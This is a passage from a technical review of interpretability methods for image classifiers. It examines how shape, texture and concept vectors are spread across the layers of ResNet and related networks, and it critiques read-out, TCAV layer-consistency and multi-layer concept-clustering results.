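The evidence that the shape share rises with network depth is weaker. In the 2021 study, the share at f5 rose from 17.0% in ResNet-50 to 18.1% in ResNet-152. *Maximizing Mutual Shape Information* reports 17.6% for ResNet-18, 18.0% for ResNet-34 and 17.0% for ResNet-50, so the share does not rise steadily across the smaller networks.

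*On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) tracks the count in a network's final convolutional layer during training. Like the other later counts for image networks, this one was taken at the end of the network, so it doesn't check the profile from f1 to f5.

### Silhouettes read from one stage and from several

The second experiment keeps spatial positions by feeding the activation maps of a frozen ResNet into a read-out module, a small convolutional probe with one or three layers of 3 × 3 filters. One module learns to separate the object from the background, a task Islam and colleagues call shape, in the sense of a silhouette. Another learns to assign each pixel to the correct category. The scores below are mean IoU in percent for one-layer read-outs.

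| Stages available to the read-out | Silhouette, ResNet-50 | Labelled regions, ResNet-50 | Silhouette, ResNet-101 | Labelled regions, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 44.7 | 4.6 | 42.3 | 4.7 |
| f2 | 52.7 | 6.4 | 53.0 | 5.6 |
| f3 | 59.6 | 10.9 | 57.7 | 9.4 |
| f4 | 70.8 | 33.9 | 73.2 | 43.6 |
| f5 | 70.6 | 50.9 | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| f2, f3 | 66.0 | 16.6 | 63.8 | 13.5 |
| f2 to f4 | 74.5 | 42.2 | 76.8 | 49.8 |
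| f2 to f5 | 77.3 | 53.7 | 78.2 | 56.2 |
| f1 to f5 | 77.3 | 52.9 | 78.2 | 55.2 |

Read-outs of silhouettes improve up to stage f4 and then level off, while read-outs of labelled regions keep improving up to f5. At f3, a read-out can roughly separate a horse from its surroundings but can't label the pixels as horse. A similar gap appears during training: after 10 of 90 epochs, the silhouette read-out on f5 had reached 97% of its final score, while the read-out for labelled regions had reached 88%.

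Islam and colleagues were surprised by how much shape they could extract from the early stages, but their scores need a baseline. A one-layer read-out on the last stage of an untrained ResNet-50 scores 48.0 for silhouettes. In the trained network, f1 scores lower than that, and f2 scores less than five points higher. Scores from the same early stages without training would be a fairer baseline, but the paper doesn't report them.

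The early stages are also at a disadvantage because the read-out's filter covers only a small part of the image there. Neighbouring positions in f2 are 4 pixels apart, so a 3 × 3 filter extends the receptive field from 35 to 43 pixels. A patch that size from the middle of a horse's flank may look like a patch of wall. On f5, the same filter extends a receptive field that already covers the whole image. The rise from f2 to f5 therefore reflects both better features and a larger receptive field.

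For ResNet-50, the read-out on f2 to f5 together scores 6.5 points higher than the best single stage for silhouettes and 2.8 points higher for labelled regions. For ResNet-101, the gains are 5.0 and 4.3 points. Adding f1 does not improve the silhouette scores and slightly lowers those for labelled regions, perhaps because the read-out has more weights to fit and no useful new information.

These gains are too large to dismiss as noise, especially since both networks show them. But the probe on f2 to f5 together also has more capacity than the one on f5 alone, with 34,560 weights per 3 × 3 filter instead of 18,432.

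A finer grid might also help the joint read-out, since f2's grid is eight times finer than f5's in each direction. But the coarse grid can't be the main obstacle. When Islam and colleagues trained the whole ResNet-50 for the silhouette task, a one-layer read-out on its last stage scored 80.2, so the grid can support a better mask. The ordinary network's f5 scores almost ten points less because the read-out can recover less of the silhouette from its features.

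*Contour Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) also found that combining layers helps. It compared how useful the five convolutional layers of a network trained on ImageNet were for finding contours. The second layer was the most useful, followed by the third and fourth, and all five together did best. The best single layer is therefore much earlier for contours than for silhouettes, although both count as shape. The capacity problem applies here too.

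### A stronger read-out on the last stage

Islam and colleagues infer from the joint gain that the late stages fail to capture some of the early shape information. But a three-layer read-out of f5 alone weakens that inference, because it scores 79.8 for silhouettes and 61.6 for labelled regions. Both scores are higher than those of any one-layer read-out in the table, including the one that uses all five stages.

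So f5 contains more information about silhouettes than a one-layer read-out can extract, and some or all of what f2 to f4 seemed to add may already have been in f5. In terms of the four patterns, information about silhouettes is divided across stages for a one-layer read-out, but may not be for a three-layer one.

Some of the improvement certainly comes from the larger read-out itself. On the untrained ResNet-50, its two extra layers raise the silhouette score from 48.0 to 58.0, about as much as they do on the trained network. For labelled regions, they barely change the untrained network's score (6.1 against 6.0) but raise the trained network's by 10.7 points. In both cases, the information must be present in f5, since the read-out has no other input.

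This doesn't prove that f5 has kept everything. The larger read-out might do better by filling in the middle of objects, while the early stages help with fine edges that f5 has lost. Average IoU doesn't separate gains in the middle of objects from gains at their edges. The data-processing argument shows only that an early stage holds at least as much information as f5.

The natural test would be a three-layer read-out on f2 to f5, but Islam and colleagues ran their three-layer read-outs only on the last stage. Results for silhouettes may not improve much, since even a ResNet-50 trained for the task reaches only 82.2 with such a read-out. There is more room for improvement on labelled regions, where the corresponding figure is 68.1.

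### Whether the silhouettes depend on shape

A read-out can find an object's silhouette in a photograph without using shape, because a difference in texture, such as fur against grass, may be enough. When Islam and colleagues tested the ordinary ResNet-50 on stylized photographs, its silhouette score was 45.7, lower than the untrained network's score on normal photographs. The network trained on Stylized ImageNet scored 60.3.

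Stylized images are a severe test for the ordinary network, which had never trained on them. Stylization repaints the object and the background in the same texture, removing both the familiar surfaces and the boundary between two textures. Still, the result suggests that much of the silhouette score on normal photographs comes from cues that stylization destroys.

On those normal photographs, the network trained on stylized images does slightly worse than the ordinary one (76.4 against 79.8 with a three-layer read-out), even though its share of shape neurons at f5 is 50% larger. The neuron count and the read-out evidently measure different things, and a larger share of shape neurons doesn't guarantee a better silhouette from the read-out.

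*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) ran a more controlled test on vision transformers. It trained linear probes on 25 models to classify patches of photographs as object or background, then filled the object and the background with random textures or colours, leaving the outline between them intact. Probes on early layers were somewhat accurate on the photographs but fell to about chance on the altered images. For many models, the probe on the best layer, usually a middle one, lost little accuracy.

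If convolutional networks behave the same way, the early-stage silhouette scores mostly reflect surface cues that happen to go with objects. This is uncertain because the study tested no convolutional networks, and the two kinds of network process early information very differently. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) offers some indirect support. It tested whether convolutional networks treat fragments of an outline as a complete figure, as people do, and found no such effect in the shallow layers. So even where an early stage responds to contours, it probably doesn't join them into a whole shape.

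### Keeping or removing shape neurons

Islam and colleagues also asked which neurons matter for segmentation. They ranked the last stage's neurons twice, by mutual information over shape pairs and over texture pairs, and trained a new read-out on only the top few percent of one ranking. Texture neurons gave better silhouettes and labelled regions than shape neurons in the ordinary ResNet-50, but shape neurons did better in the network trained on stylized images.

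The neurons' behavior differs between the two networks in the expected direction, which supports the ranking. The difference also fits the suspicion that silhouettes in the ordinary network depend heavily on texture.

A second version of the experiment removes neurons without retraining the read-out. The table shows how many points of mean IoU each network loses when 300 of its 2,048 neurons are set to zero.

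| Neurons removed | Silhouette, ordinary | Labelled regions, ordinary | Silhouette, stylized | Labelled regions, stylized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 9.0 | 12.9 | 17.8 | 27.9 |
| Texture | 4.3 | 13.3 | 21.4 | 25.8 |
| Residual | 7.7 | 10.9 | 14.1 | 23.6 |

Islam and colleagues conclude that the network trained on stylized images relies more on its shape neurons than the ordinary network does. Its scores do fall more when those neurons are removed, but they also fall more when any other group of neurons is removed. The two networks also seem to have had different read-outs. Before any neurons are removed, the ordinary network's scores match those of the one-layer read-out, while the stylized-image network's scores match those of the three-layer read-out.

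Within each network, the pattern is mixed. For silhouettes, removing texture neurons hurts the stylized network most and the ordinary network least, the reverse of what the first version would suggest. Differences of a point or two mean little, since removing 300 shape neurons from the stylized network leaves a slightly better silhouette score than removing 200 (58.6 against 57.3).

Both versions measure how well an added read-out can segment objects, which the network was not trained to do, so neither shows what the network uses to classify images. Testing that would require removing the same channels and running the network's own classifier on the remaining ones.

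## Whether a concept vector means the same thing in different layers

Probes for "striped" are more than 96% accurate in every layer of ResNet-50 that Nicolson and colleagues tested, but they may not all detect the same thing. One might respond to any parallel edges and another to the coats of striped animals, and both could still reach that accuracy.

The entries of vectors from different layers don't correspond, so Nicolson and colleagues compare the vectors' effects. They add the early layer's vector to that layer's activations and compute the later layer's activations from the result. If the two vectors mean the same thing, the later activations should change exactly as they would if the later layer's vector were added to them directly.

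### When two vectors are consistent

Let f be the part of the network between the two layers, a the activations of the early layer, and v1 and v2 the concept vectors of the early and the later layer. The vectors are layer consistent if

f(a + v1) = f(a) + v2 for every input.

The difficulty is "every input". Since v2 is fixed, adding v1 must have the same effect on a zebra, a teapot and an empty road. Nicolson and colleagues prove that very few functions allow this:

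1. Differentiate both sides with respect to a. Because v2 is constant, it drops out, which leaves f′(a + v1) = f′(a).
2. The derivative of f therefore repeats whenever the activations move by v1, so it is periodic along v1.
3. Split the derivative into a constant matrix M, which accounts for the total change over one period, and a remainder g′, whose contributions cancel over one period.
4. Integrate to get f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b. Because the remainder cancels, g itself is periodic along v1.
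5. Moving by v1 leaves g unchanged, so the whole effect comes from the linear part, and v2 = Mv1. A concept vector can't be zero, so Mv1 can't be zero either.

Layer consistency requires f to be linear along v1, apart from a ripple that repeats with every step of v1. Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that a network would contain a ripple with exactly this period. A ReLU network cannot contain one, because it consists of finitely many linear pieces and so changes slope only finitely many times along any straight line, while a repeating ripple would change slope infinitely many times. A layer-consistent ReLU network must therefore be exactly linear along v1 from every starting point.

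A single ReLU unit can violate this requirement. Adding 0.5 to its input raises its output by 0.5 if the input was 2, by 0.3 if it was −0.2, and not at all if it was −2, so no fixed v2 can match all three changes. A sigmoid unit has the same problem. Adding 1 to its input raises its output by 0.23 if the input was 0, but by only 0.03 if it was 3.

This argument applies to almost any direction in a nonlinear network, including a random one, and not just to a vector for stripes. It is therefore more useful to ask how far real concept vectors are from being consistent across layers.

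### Measuring the inconsistency

Nicolson and colleagues measure the distance between the two results:

consistency error = ‖f(a1 + v1) − (a2 + v2)‖,

where a1 and a2 are the activations of the two layers for the same image. They shrink each vector to 1% of the average length of the activations in its layer, so that the altered activations still resemble real ones. The early vector is always an ordinary CAV, while the later one comes from one of several sources. The table gives the results for "striped" near the end of ResNet-50.

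| Vector in the later layer | Source | Consistency error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | Gradient descent that makes the error as small as possible | Lowest, but not zero |
| Trained | An ordinary probe for the same concept | Above the optimised vector |
| Projected | The early vector, passed through f as if it were a set of activations | Not zero |
| Random | A probe fitted to random images, or random numbers | Above the trained vector |

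For any one image, setting v2 = f(a1 + v1) − a2 makes the error zero, so the error left after optimisation shows how much the effect of v1 varies from image to image. The projected vector adds little, because f expects a full set of activations and its output also includes the network's constant terms.

The trained vector does better than a random vector, so the two probes have something in common, but it does worse than the optimised vector, so ordinary training doesn't find the closest available match. Nicolson and colleagues also varied the later vector's length between zero and twice the usual value. The smallest error was not much lower, so a poor choice of length doesn't explain the inconsistency.

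### Layers that give contradictory answers

To see whether these differences affect explanations, Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a set of artificial images for which they knew what each class depends on. Each image shows four objects that vary in size, brightness and position, as well as in three concepts: colour, shape and texture (solid, spotted or striped). Each class combines two or three of these concepts, such as "striped squares" or "solid red squares". A small network with six convolutional layers learned to classify new images with 99.98% accuracy.

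Probes in this network recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy in each layer tested. But judging by TCAV scores, "cross" has a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in the fourth layer and a negative one in the fifth. The fourth-layer result is probably misleading, since turning a red square into a cross can't make the class more likely.

In ResNet-50, the "striped" concept appears to raise the scores for tigers and leopards in the second block of stage 4, but in earlier layers these classes seem not to be sensitive to stripes at all. An analyst who tested only one layer could reach either conclusion, depending on the layer, even with an accurate probe.

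To find out how common such disagreements are, Nicolson and colleagues check whether each layer's TCAV score is above or below the average score for random vectors, which is usually close to 0.5. They count only statistically significant scores:

layer consistency score = |2 × (share of layers above the random average − 0.5)|

If six of eight layers are above the average, the share is 0.75 and the score is |2 × 0.25| = 0.5. The score is 1 if all eight are on the same side and 0 if they split four to four.

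| | Elements | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of a concept and a class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs with a score of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Pairs with a score of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

Contradictions are therefore a minority, though not negligible. If each of eight layers had an equal, independent chance of falling on either side, the mean score would be about 0.27, and 93% of pairs would score 0.5 or less.

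The score can also miss disagreements. It counts 0.51 and 1.00 as agreement because both are above 0.5. It ignores layers without a significant result, so stripes on tigers could count as perfectly consistent. The ImageNet test covers only stage 3 and the first two blocks of stage 4. It leaves out the early stages, where a vector for "striped" would probably differ most from a late one.

When two layers give conflicting results, probe accuracy doesn't always help to decide which result to trust. Nicolson and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested whether the network was sensitive to rulers in the photographs. The TCAV scores suggested that rulers had a positive influence in the fifth block of stage 3 and a negative one in the last block of stage 4. The accuracies of the two probes differed by less than one percentage point, and Nicolson and colleagues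 drew no conclusion about rulers.

### What a contradiction implies

The chain rule shows what must be true when two layers disagree. Let h1 and h2 be the rest of the network from the early and the later layer up to the class's logit, so that h1(a1) = h2(f(a1)). The early layer's sensitivity for an image is

∇h1(a1) · v1 = ∇h2(a2) · (J v1),

where the matrix J lists how strongly each activation in the later layer responds to each activation in the early one. J v1 is the early vector carried forward to the later layer. It has exactly the same sensitivity there as v1 has in the early layer, however nonlinear the network is.

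If the trained vector v2 pointed in the direction of J v1 for every photograph, the two TCAV scores would be identical. Suppose the early layer scores 1.0 and the later one 0.2. Then v1 raises the logit for every photograph, but v2 raises it for only 20% of them. For at least the other 80%, v2 can't be the carried-forward version of v1.

Concept vectors from two layers may be similar even if the logit's sensitivities to them have opposite signs. Suppose the later layer has two activations, the earlier layer's vector v1 maps to J v1 = (2, 0) in that layer, the later layer's own vector v2 is (2, 1), and the gradient of the logit is (1, −3). The sensitivities are 2 and −1, although J v1 and v2 are only 27 degrees apart. Matching signs are also only weak evidence that the vectors represent the same thing, because every vector less than 90 degrees from the gradient has a positive sensitivity and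 every vector more than 90 degrees from it has a negative one.

The chain rule also shows that layer consistency is a stricter requirement than agreement between TCAV scores. For example, if a layer has a single sigmoid unit and v1 and v2 are both 1, the vectors aren't layer consistent, because the effect of v1 on the output depends on the starting point. But both vectors always increase the output, so their TCAV scores are the same. A failure of layer consistency therefore can't by itself explain why TCAV scores from different layers conflict.

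Nonlinearity may still contribute, because J differs from image to image and a fixed v2 can match J v1 only approximately. But a large contradiction requires a mismatch in many images.

### Noise and poorly aimed vectors

The random images used as negatives could cause part of the disagreement. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) show in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Even with many random images, sensitivities close to zero can keep the TCAV score unstable, as Schnoor and colleagues also found, so it might be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Nicolson and colleagues averaged over 30 CAVs per concept and layer and required significance at the 1% level, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the contradictions they found.

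A more systematic problem is that a probe's weights may not point in the concept's direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call this directional divergence in *Navigating Neural Space*. Training a linear classifier finds the weights that best separate the two sets of images, and those weights may use activations unrelated to the concept to cancel out distracting signals.

Suppose stripes raise the first of two activations by 1 and leave the second unchanged, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). Bright light raises both activations by the same amount. The best classifier removes the effect of the light by subtracting the second activation from the first, so its weights are close to (1, −1). If the gradient of the zebra logit is (1, 2), a step along the true direction raises the logit by 1, but a step along the classifier's weights lowers it by 1. TCAV would therefore get the sign of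 the concept's effect wrong, even though the classifier is accurate. If distractions such as the light differ between layers, the sign can differ between layers too.

Pahde and colleagues recommend computing a CAV in the simplest way, by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. In the example, light affects both averages equally, so the subtraction cancels it out and gives (1, 0).

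They tested this on images where they could add or remove a concept, for example by printing a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. The true direction for each photograph is the difference between its activations with and without the timestamp. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than a classifier's weights were, although the weights were better at separating the images.

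Another test used networks trained on artificial birds whose class depended on a single part, such as the wing. In a VGG16, the classifier's weights gave a negative sensitivity to the wing in some images, even though the network had no other valid way to recognise the class.

Such pairs of images offer another way to examine layer consistency. Suppose that adding the timestamp to one photograph changes the activations in two layers by d1 and d2. Then f(a1 + d1) = a2 + d2, because both sides are the later layer's activations for the photograph with the timestamp. The concept's actual effect on any one image is therefore always consistent across layers. Inconsistency arises when a single vector has to represent that effect in every image, or when the vector doesn't capture the effect at all.

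### Whether better vectors agree

If poorly aimed vectors caused most of the contradictions, replacing them with differences of averages should make the layers agree. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of vector in several networks. They calculated each layer's agreement with the network's averaged final activations by taking the difference between their TCAV scores, averaging it over concepts and classes, and subtracting the result from 1. The table shows their results for ResNet-50. "Classifier" refers to the weights of a support vector machine, the usual linear classifier for CAVs.

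| Layer | ImageNet, classifier | ImageNet, averages | Skin lesions, classifier | Skin lesions, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 4, block 3 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.762 | 1.000 |
| Stage 4, block 2 | 0.932 | 0.662 | 0.735 | 0.998 |
| Stage 4, block 1 | 0.795 | 0.631 | 0.756 | 0.989 |
| Stage 3, block 6 | 0.540 | 0.352 | 0.678 | 0.903 |
| Stage 3, block 5 | 0.443 | 0.244 | 0.708 | 0.885 |

For skin lesions, using the difference of averages removes most of the disagreement, as expected if directional divergence causes it. On ImageNet, where the concept was stripes and the classes were animals such as zebras and tigers, it increases the disagreement in every layer except the last.

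Noise doesn't explain the ImageNet figures. Using averages reduced the typical spread of TCAV scores between repeated fittings from 0.134 to 0.047, so each layer's scores became more stable while agreement between layers fell. The earlier layers weren't merely uninformative either. A layer whose scores were all 0.5 would have an agreement of at least 0.5, so an agreement of 0.244 means that some scores were on opposite sides of 0.5.

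Aslam and colleagues suggest that the difference of averages may be a worse vector on a task as complex as ImageNet, and recommend the classifier there. But for stripes, the classifier's agreement also drops to 0.443, so changing the type of vector didn't solve the problem. The ImageNet result covers only this concept and a handful of classes, and may not hold for others.

### Entangled concepts

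Subtracting the averages cancels out unrelated features only if they are equally common in both sets of images. Images of striped patterns probably contain fewer animals, faces and landscapes than random photographs do, so a vector for "striped" may also represent the absence of animals. That could lower the score for "tiger" in some layers but not in others.

Nicolson and colleagues call such vectors entangled, and demonstrated the effect with a version of Elements in which only triangles could be red. "Red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", but it hadn't when colours and shapes were independent. The network was probably not relying on red, because triangles could still have other colours and it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles.

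Even without such a correlation, the vector for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green", because an object can have only one colour. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), a basic weakness of CAVs is likewise that a concept's score includes the contributions of correlated concepts.

Entanglement can explain a contradiction between layers only if it varies between them. If the vector for "striped" also encoded the absence of an animal to the same degree in every layer, the scores would be misleading but could still agree. Some variation seems likely, because later layers separate animals from other things more clearly. Nicolson and colleagues didn't test whether this variation accounts for the contradictions they found.

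### Different parts of a concept

Nicolson and colleagues conjecture that vectors in different layers represent different components of the same concept. To illustrate this, they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to increase the activations along a concept vector. For "car", the images from early layers contained many box-like forms but nothing recognisable as a car, while those from later layers contained whole sections of cars.

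These pictures fit the earlier finding of Konz and colleagues that probes for snakes relied on skin-like textures in an early layer and on whole snakes later, but they don't show that the concept is divided across layers. They may instead reflect the refined pattern, in which the network uses the boxes to build its later representation of cars, and the late vector might already capture everything useful in the early one.

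The pictures also can't rule out entanglement. Box-like forms could be part of the concept "car", or they could come from the buildings and road signs that often appear in photographs of cars. Contradictory TCAV scores from two layers are equally ambiguous, because inaccurate concept vectors could produce them even if both layers represented the concept identically.

### Comparing the layers

Nicolson and colleagues advise analysts to create vectors in several layers and compare the results, whereas He and colleagues propose merging the vectors into one global vector. Unlike Nicolson and colleagues, Aslam and colleagues suggest testing only the averaged final activations and using the result for the last five layers, because the last few layers often agree. In their own ImageNet test, this shortcut would have misled analysts about the last two blocks of stage 3, even with the classifier they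 recommend.

Agreement between layers doesn't guarantee a sound explanation, though. In the melanoma network, the TCAV scores for many medical concepts, such as irregular streaks, were consistent across layers and matched what doctors would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that they couldn't interpret the scores. The probes were only 50 to 65% accurate when the negatives were random images. Accuracy rose to 60 to 75% when the negatives were images that lacked the feature, but vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any other concept's vector. In every layer, the vectors apparently represented something other than the concepts they were labelled with.

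The chain rule suggests a more direct comparison than checking whether the scores match. For each image, an analyst could multiply the early vector v1 by the Jacobian J between the two layers and measure the angle between J v1 and the later layer's trained vector. If J v1 points in nearly the same direction for most images but the trained vector points elsewhere, the early vector has a stable counterpart that training the later probe did not find. If the direction of J v1 varies widely across images, no single vector in the later layer can represent the early one.

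## Putting several layers side by side in one analysis

The simplest way to analyse several layers together is to concatenate their activations. The analyst enlarges the layers' activation maps to a common size and stacks them, so that each position in the image has one long vector with a separate section for each layer. Adding the layers' vectors instead would combine entries that don't correspond. Most probes and clustering methods that work on one layer also work on the stack.

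### One long descriptor for every pixel

The idea goes back to *Hypercolumns for Object Segmentation and Fine-grained Localization* (2014), which calls the list of activations from several layers at one pixel a hypercolumn. Its aim was to outline objects and locate their parts. These tasks depend on an object's exact position and pose, which an image classifier does better to ignore. The object's category is easy to read from the coarse grid of a late layer but hard to read from the finer grid of an early one. A hypercolumn includes both kinds of layer, so a pixel-by-pixel classifier can use the category information and the fine grid together.

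Hypercolumns scored 3.3 points higher at locating keypoints on a body than earlier methods that used only the top layer. The top layer alone is therefore a poor choice for this task, but the task may not need several layers, because a single earlier layer with a finer grid might also have beaten the top one.

If we combine the final layers of ResNet-50's four stages, each descriptor has 256 + 512 + 1,024 + 2,048 = 3,840 entries. One descriptor for each pixel of a 224 by 224 image makes about 193 million numbers, 128 times as many as the four layers produced. The extra numbers contain no new information, because they are interpolated from the values of neighbouring cells. Each cell of stage 4's grid corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, so sharp differences within that square can only come from the earlier layers.

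### Clustering the descriptors into concepts

Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe (2022), in *ECLAD*, use such descriptors to find concepts without labelled examples. If A1 to An are the activation maps of the chosen layers and U enlarges a map to the size of the image, the descriptor is

d = [U(A1), U(A2), …, U(An)],

read off at one pixel. The k-means algorithm then sorts the descriptors from all images into a chosen number of clusters, each with a centre. The pixels closest to the same centre form a concept, which a person can inspect and name. In a new image, the method marks a concept by finding the pixels whose descriptors are closest to its centre.

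Posada-Moreno and colleagues tested ECLAD on artificial images that showed either the letter A or the letter B, along with a plus sign that was irrelevant to the class. In a ResNet-34, ECLAD found a concept for each of the three characters. ACE, the method from *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, found none for the letter A. ACE uses a single layer near the top, but it also cuts the image into patches before the network processes them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layers. Across five architectures and 20 random seeds, the two methods located the relevant parts of the images about equally well. ACE did better on parts with clear boundaries, while ECLAD did better on parts without them, such as the stroke that distinguishes an O from a C.

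Comparing different sets of layers within ECLAD is more informative. With a single layer, the concepts found depended heavily on the layer's depth. Some layers produced a few high-level concepts and missed the intermediate ones, while others produced low-level features such as edges and missed the high-level concepts. Combining layers from several depths produced both intermediate and high-level concepts. Using more than three layers also reduced halos, in which the marked region extends beyond the object because the network's representation of the object spreads with depth.

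This supports using several layers when the analyst doesn't know which concepts to expect. Posada-Moreno and colleagues present it as a practical advantage, because nobody has to search for the right layer. But if edges come from one layer and letters from another, each concept could still be confined to one layer. The reduction in halos is closer to a gain from combining layers, since a late layer may identify the object while an early one helps to trace its boundary. However, that gain is in showing where the concept appears in the image, and a finer grid may account for much of it.

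In a follow-up, *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0*, Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues (2023) applied the method to networks that inspect textiles, carbon-fibre parts and solar panels. The concepts matched the visual cues that human experts would use. Textiles are a natural test for texture, but the match doesn't show whether the extra layers helped, because the follow-up kept ECLAD's descriptors and changed how it calculates a concept's importance.

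### How the scale of a layer changes the clusters

When several layers are stacked and clustered with k-means, a layer with larger activations or more channels has more influence on the clusters. This is because k-means compares descriptors by squared distance, and the squared distance between two stacked descriptors is the sum of the squared distances in the individual layers.

In an invented example, each of two layers contributes one number. The early layer gives 1 for stripes and 0 for plain surfaces, and the late layer gives 1 for zebras and 0 for everything else.

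| Pixel | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra's striped flank | 1 | 1 |
| Striped deckchair | 1 | 0 |
| Zebra's plain muzzle | 0 | 1 |

The flank is equally far from the deckchair and the muzzle, at a squared distance of 1 from each. If the early layer's activations were twice as large, the flank would be closer to the deckchair, and the cluster would mean "striped". If the late layer's were twice as large, the flank would be closer to the muzzle, and the cluster would mean "zebra". The relative scale of the two layers alone can therefore determine whether the cluster represents a texture or an object.

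ECLAD's formula stacks the maps without rescaling them. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation*, correct for this in a similar method called NAVE by rescaling each layer's section of the descriptor to length one, then shrinking it more for layers with more channels. To test how much information the clusters carry, they measured the share of each image that each cluster covers and trained a classifier on these shares alone. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent for three sets of stages of a ResNet-50 that they first fine-tuned on each dataset.

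| Images | ResNet-50 itself | Stage 4 | Stages 3 and 4 | Stages 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| STL10 (everyday objects) | 87.6 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 |
| CUB200 (bird species) | 56.8 | 61.6 | 66.0 | 54.6 |

Adding stage 3 to stage 4 helps considerably with bird species, but adding stage 2 as well makes the result worse than using stage 4 alone. Boubekki and colleagues recommend the last two stages for ResNet-50 and larger ResNets, the last three for small ResNets, and only the last block for vision transformers.

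The drop with three stages may be due more to the correction than to stage 2. With only stages 3 and 4, the shrinking limits stage 4 to about a fifth of the largest possible squared distance between two descriptors. Adding stage 2 lowers stage 4's limit to about a twentieth, so the clusters mostly follow the earlier stages. When Boubekki and colleagues kept the rescaling to length one but left out the shrinking, the three stages scored 90.2% on STL10 and the last two scored 90.0%. They ran this check on MNIST and STL10 but not on CUB200, where the drop was largest.

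The gain on bird species from combining stages 3 and 4 is harder to dismiss. This ResNet-50 has dilated filters, which skip positions to cover a wider area, in its last stage. Networks usually do this to keep the grid from getting coarser, so stage 3's grid was probably no finer than stage 4's. But the comparison doesn't include stage 3 alone, and if stage 3 scored 66% by itself, there would be no gain from combining the two.

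### One vector for each image and layer

ECLAD and NAVE discover their own concepts, so they can't directly test a concept that the analyst has chosen. *GCPV*, the 2023 paper that gave the spread of texture and shape across layers as a reason for combining them, starts from labelled concepts. Its name stands for "guided concept projection vectors". Mikriukov and colleagues build the vectors as follows:

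1. Take one image with an outline of the concept, such as a horse, and choose a layer of the network.
2. Give each channel of that layer a weight, starting at 1, and turn the weighted activation maps into a predicted mask, much as Net2Vec does.
3. Adjust the weights until the result matches this one outline as closely as possible.
4. Repeat the fitting separately for every other chosen layer.
5. Join the weights from all the layers end to end to form one long vector for the image.

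In step 3, the fitting minimises

average |predicted mask − true mask| + (‖v‖₁ + ‖v‖₂) / C,

where v is the list of weights and C the number of channels. The first part measures the error at each position. The second part penalises large weights, with ‖v‖₁ for the sum of their absolute values and ‖v‖₂ for the vector's length.

Mikriukov and colleagues then cluster the resulting vectors, one per image. They repeatedly merge the most similar groups into a complete tree, then split each branch from the top down until more than 80% of its vectors belong to one category or it contains fewer than 5% of all the vectors. A stricter setting uses 90% and 2.5%. The average of a cluster's vectors serves as a general vector for the concept, or for a variant of it, such as distant cars.

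A new image also needs an outline. The method fits a vector to the outlined region and assigns the region the category of the most similar known vectors or of the nearest cluster centre. The test therefore measures how well the vectors distinguish a horse from a cat once someone has marked where the animal is.

### What the extra layers added

Mikriukov and colleagues compared layer 10 alone, layers 10 and 20 together, and layers 10, 17 and 20 together in YOLOv5, the object detector they also used for their LoCE vectors. The F1 scores come from tests on six categories (car, motorcycle, airplane, cat, horse and elephant), and purity is the share of vectors that belong to the most common category in their cluster. All figures are averages over 50 runs.

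| Measure | Layer 10 | Layers 10 and 20 | Layers 10, 17 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, five nearest neighbours | 0.857 | 0.859 | 0.867 |
| F1, nine nearest neighbours | 0.847 | 0.853 | 0.859 |
| F1, nearest cluster centre | 0.891 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| Purity, relaxed setting | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Purity, strict setting | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Number of clusters, relaxed setting | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
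| Number of clusters, strict setting | 20.4 | 17.2 | 16.9 |

Both gains are smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which is about 0.03. With 100 vectors per category and a fifth of them reserved for testing, each run has about 120 test images. An increase in F1 from 0.857 to 0.867 therefore corresponds to roughly one more correct answer, and an increase from 0.891 to 0.907 to about two.

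The gains may still be real, because an average over 50 runs varies much less than a single run. Three layers also beat one in all five classification tests, three with different numbers of neighbours and two with different cluster settings. But the five tests use the same vectors, and the 50 runs draw on the same pool of images, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests and runs would. The improvement for these six categories is small but probably real.

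The clustering results only partly support Mikriukov and colleagues' claim that multi-layer vectors give purer and fewer clusters. The number of clusters falls only under the strict setting. Purity rises under both the strict and relaxed settings, but the procedure partly determines purity because it keeps splitting a large branch until the branch passes the purity threshold. The quality of the outlines matters more than the number of layers. Replacing the exact outlines with rectangular boxes lowered the purity of the three-layer clusters from 0.90 to 0.85 under the relaxed setting, a larger change than the gain from the extra layers.

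### Why the gain doesn't show a divided concept

Mikriukov and colleagues experimented with vehicles and animals and didn't test for texture or shape. Layer 10 might contribute a horse's outline and layer 17 the texture of its coat, but the categories would also be easier to tell apart if both layers encoded the same property and made different mistakes.

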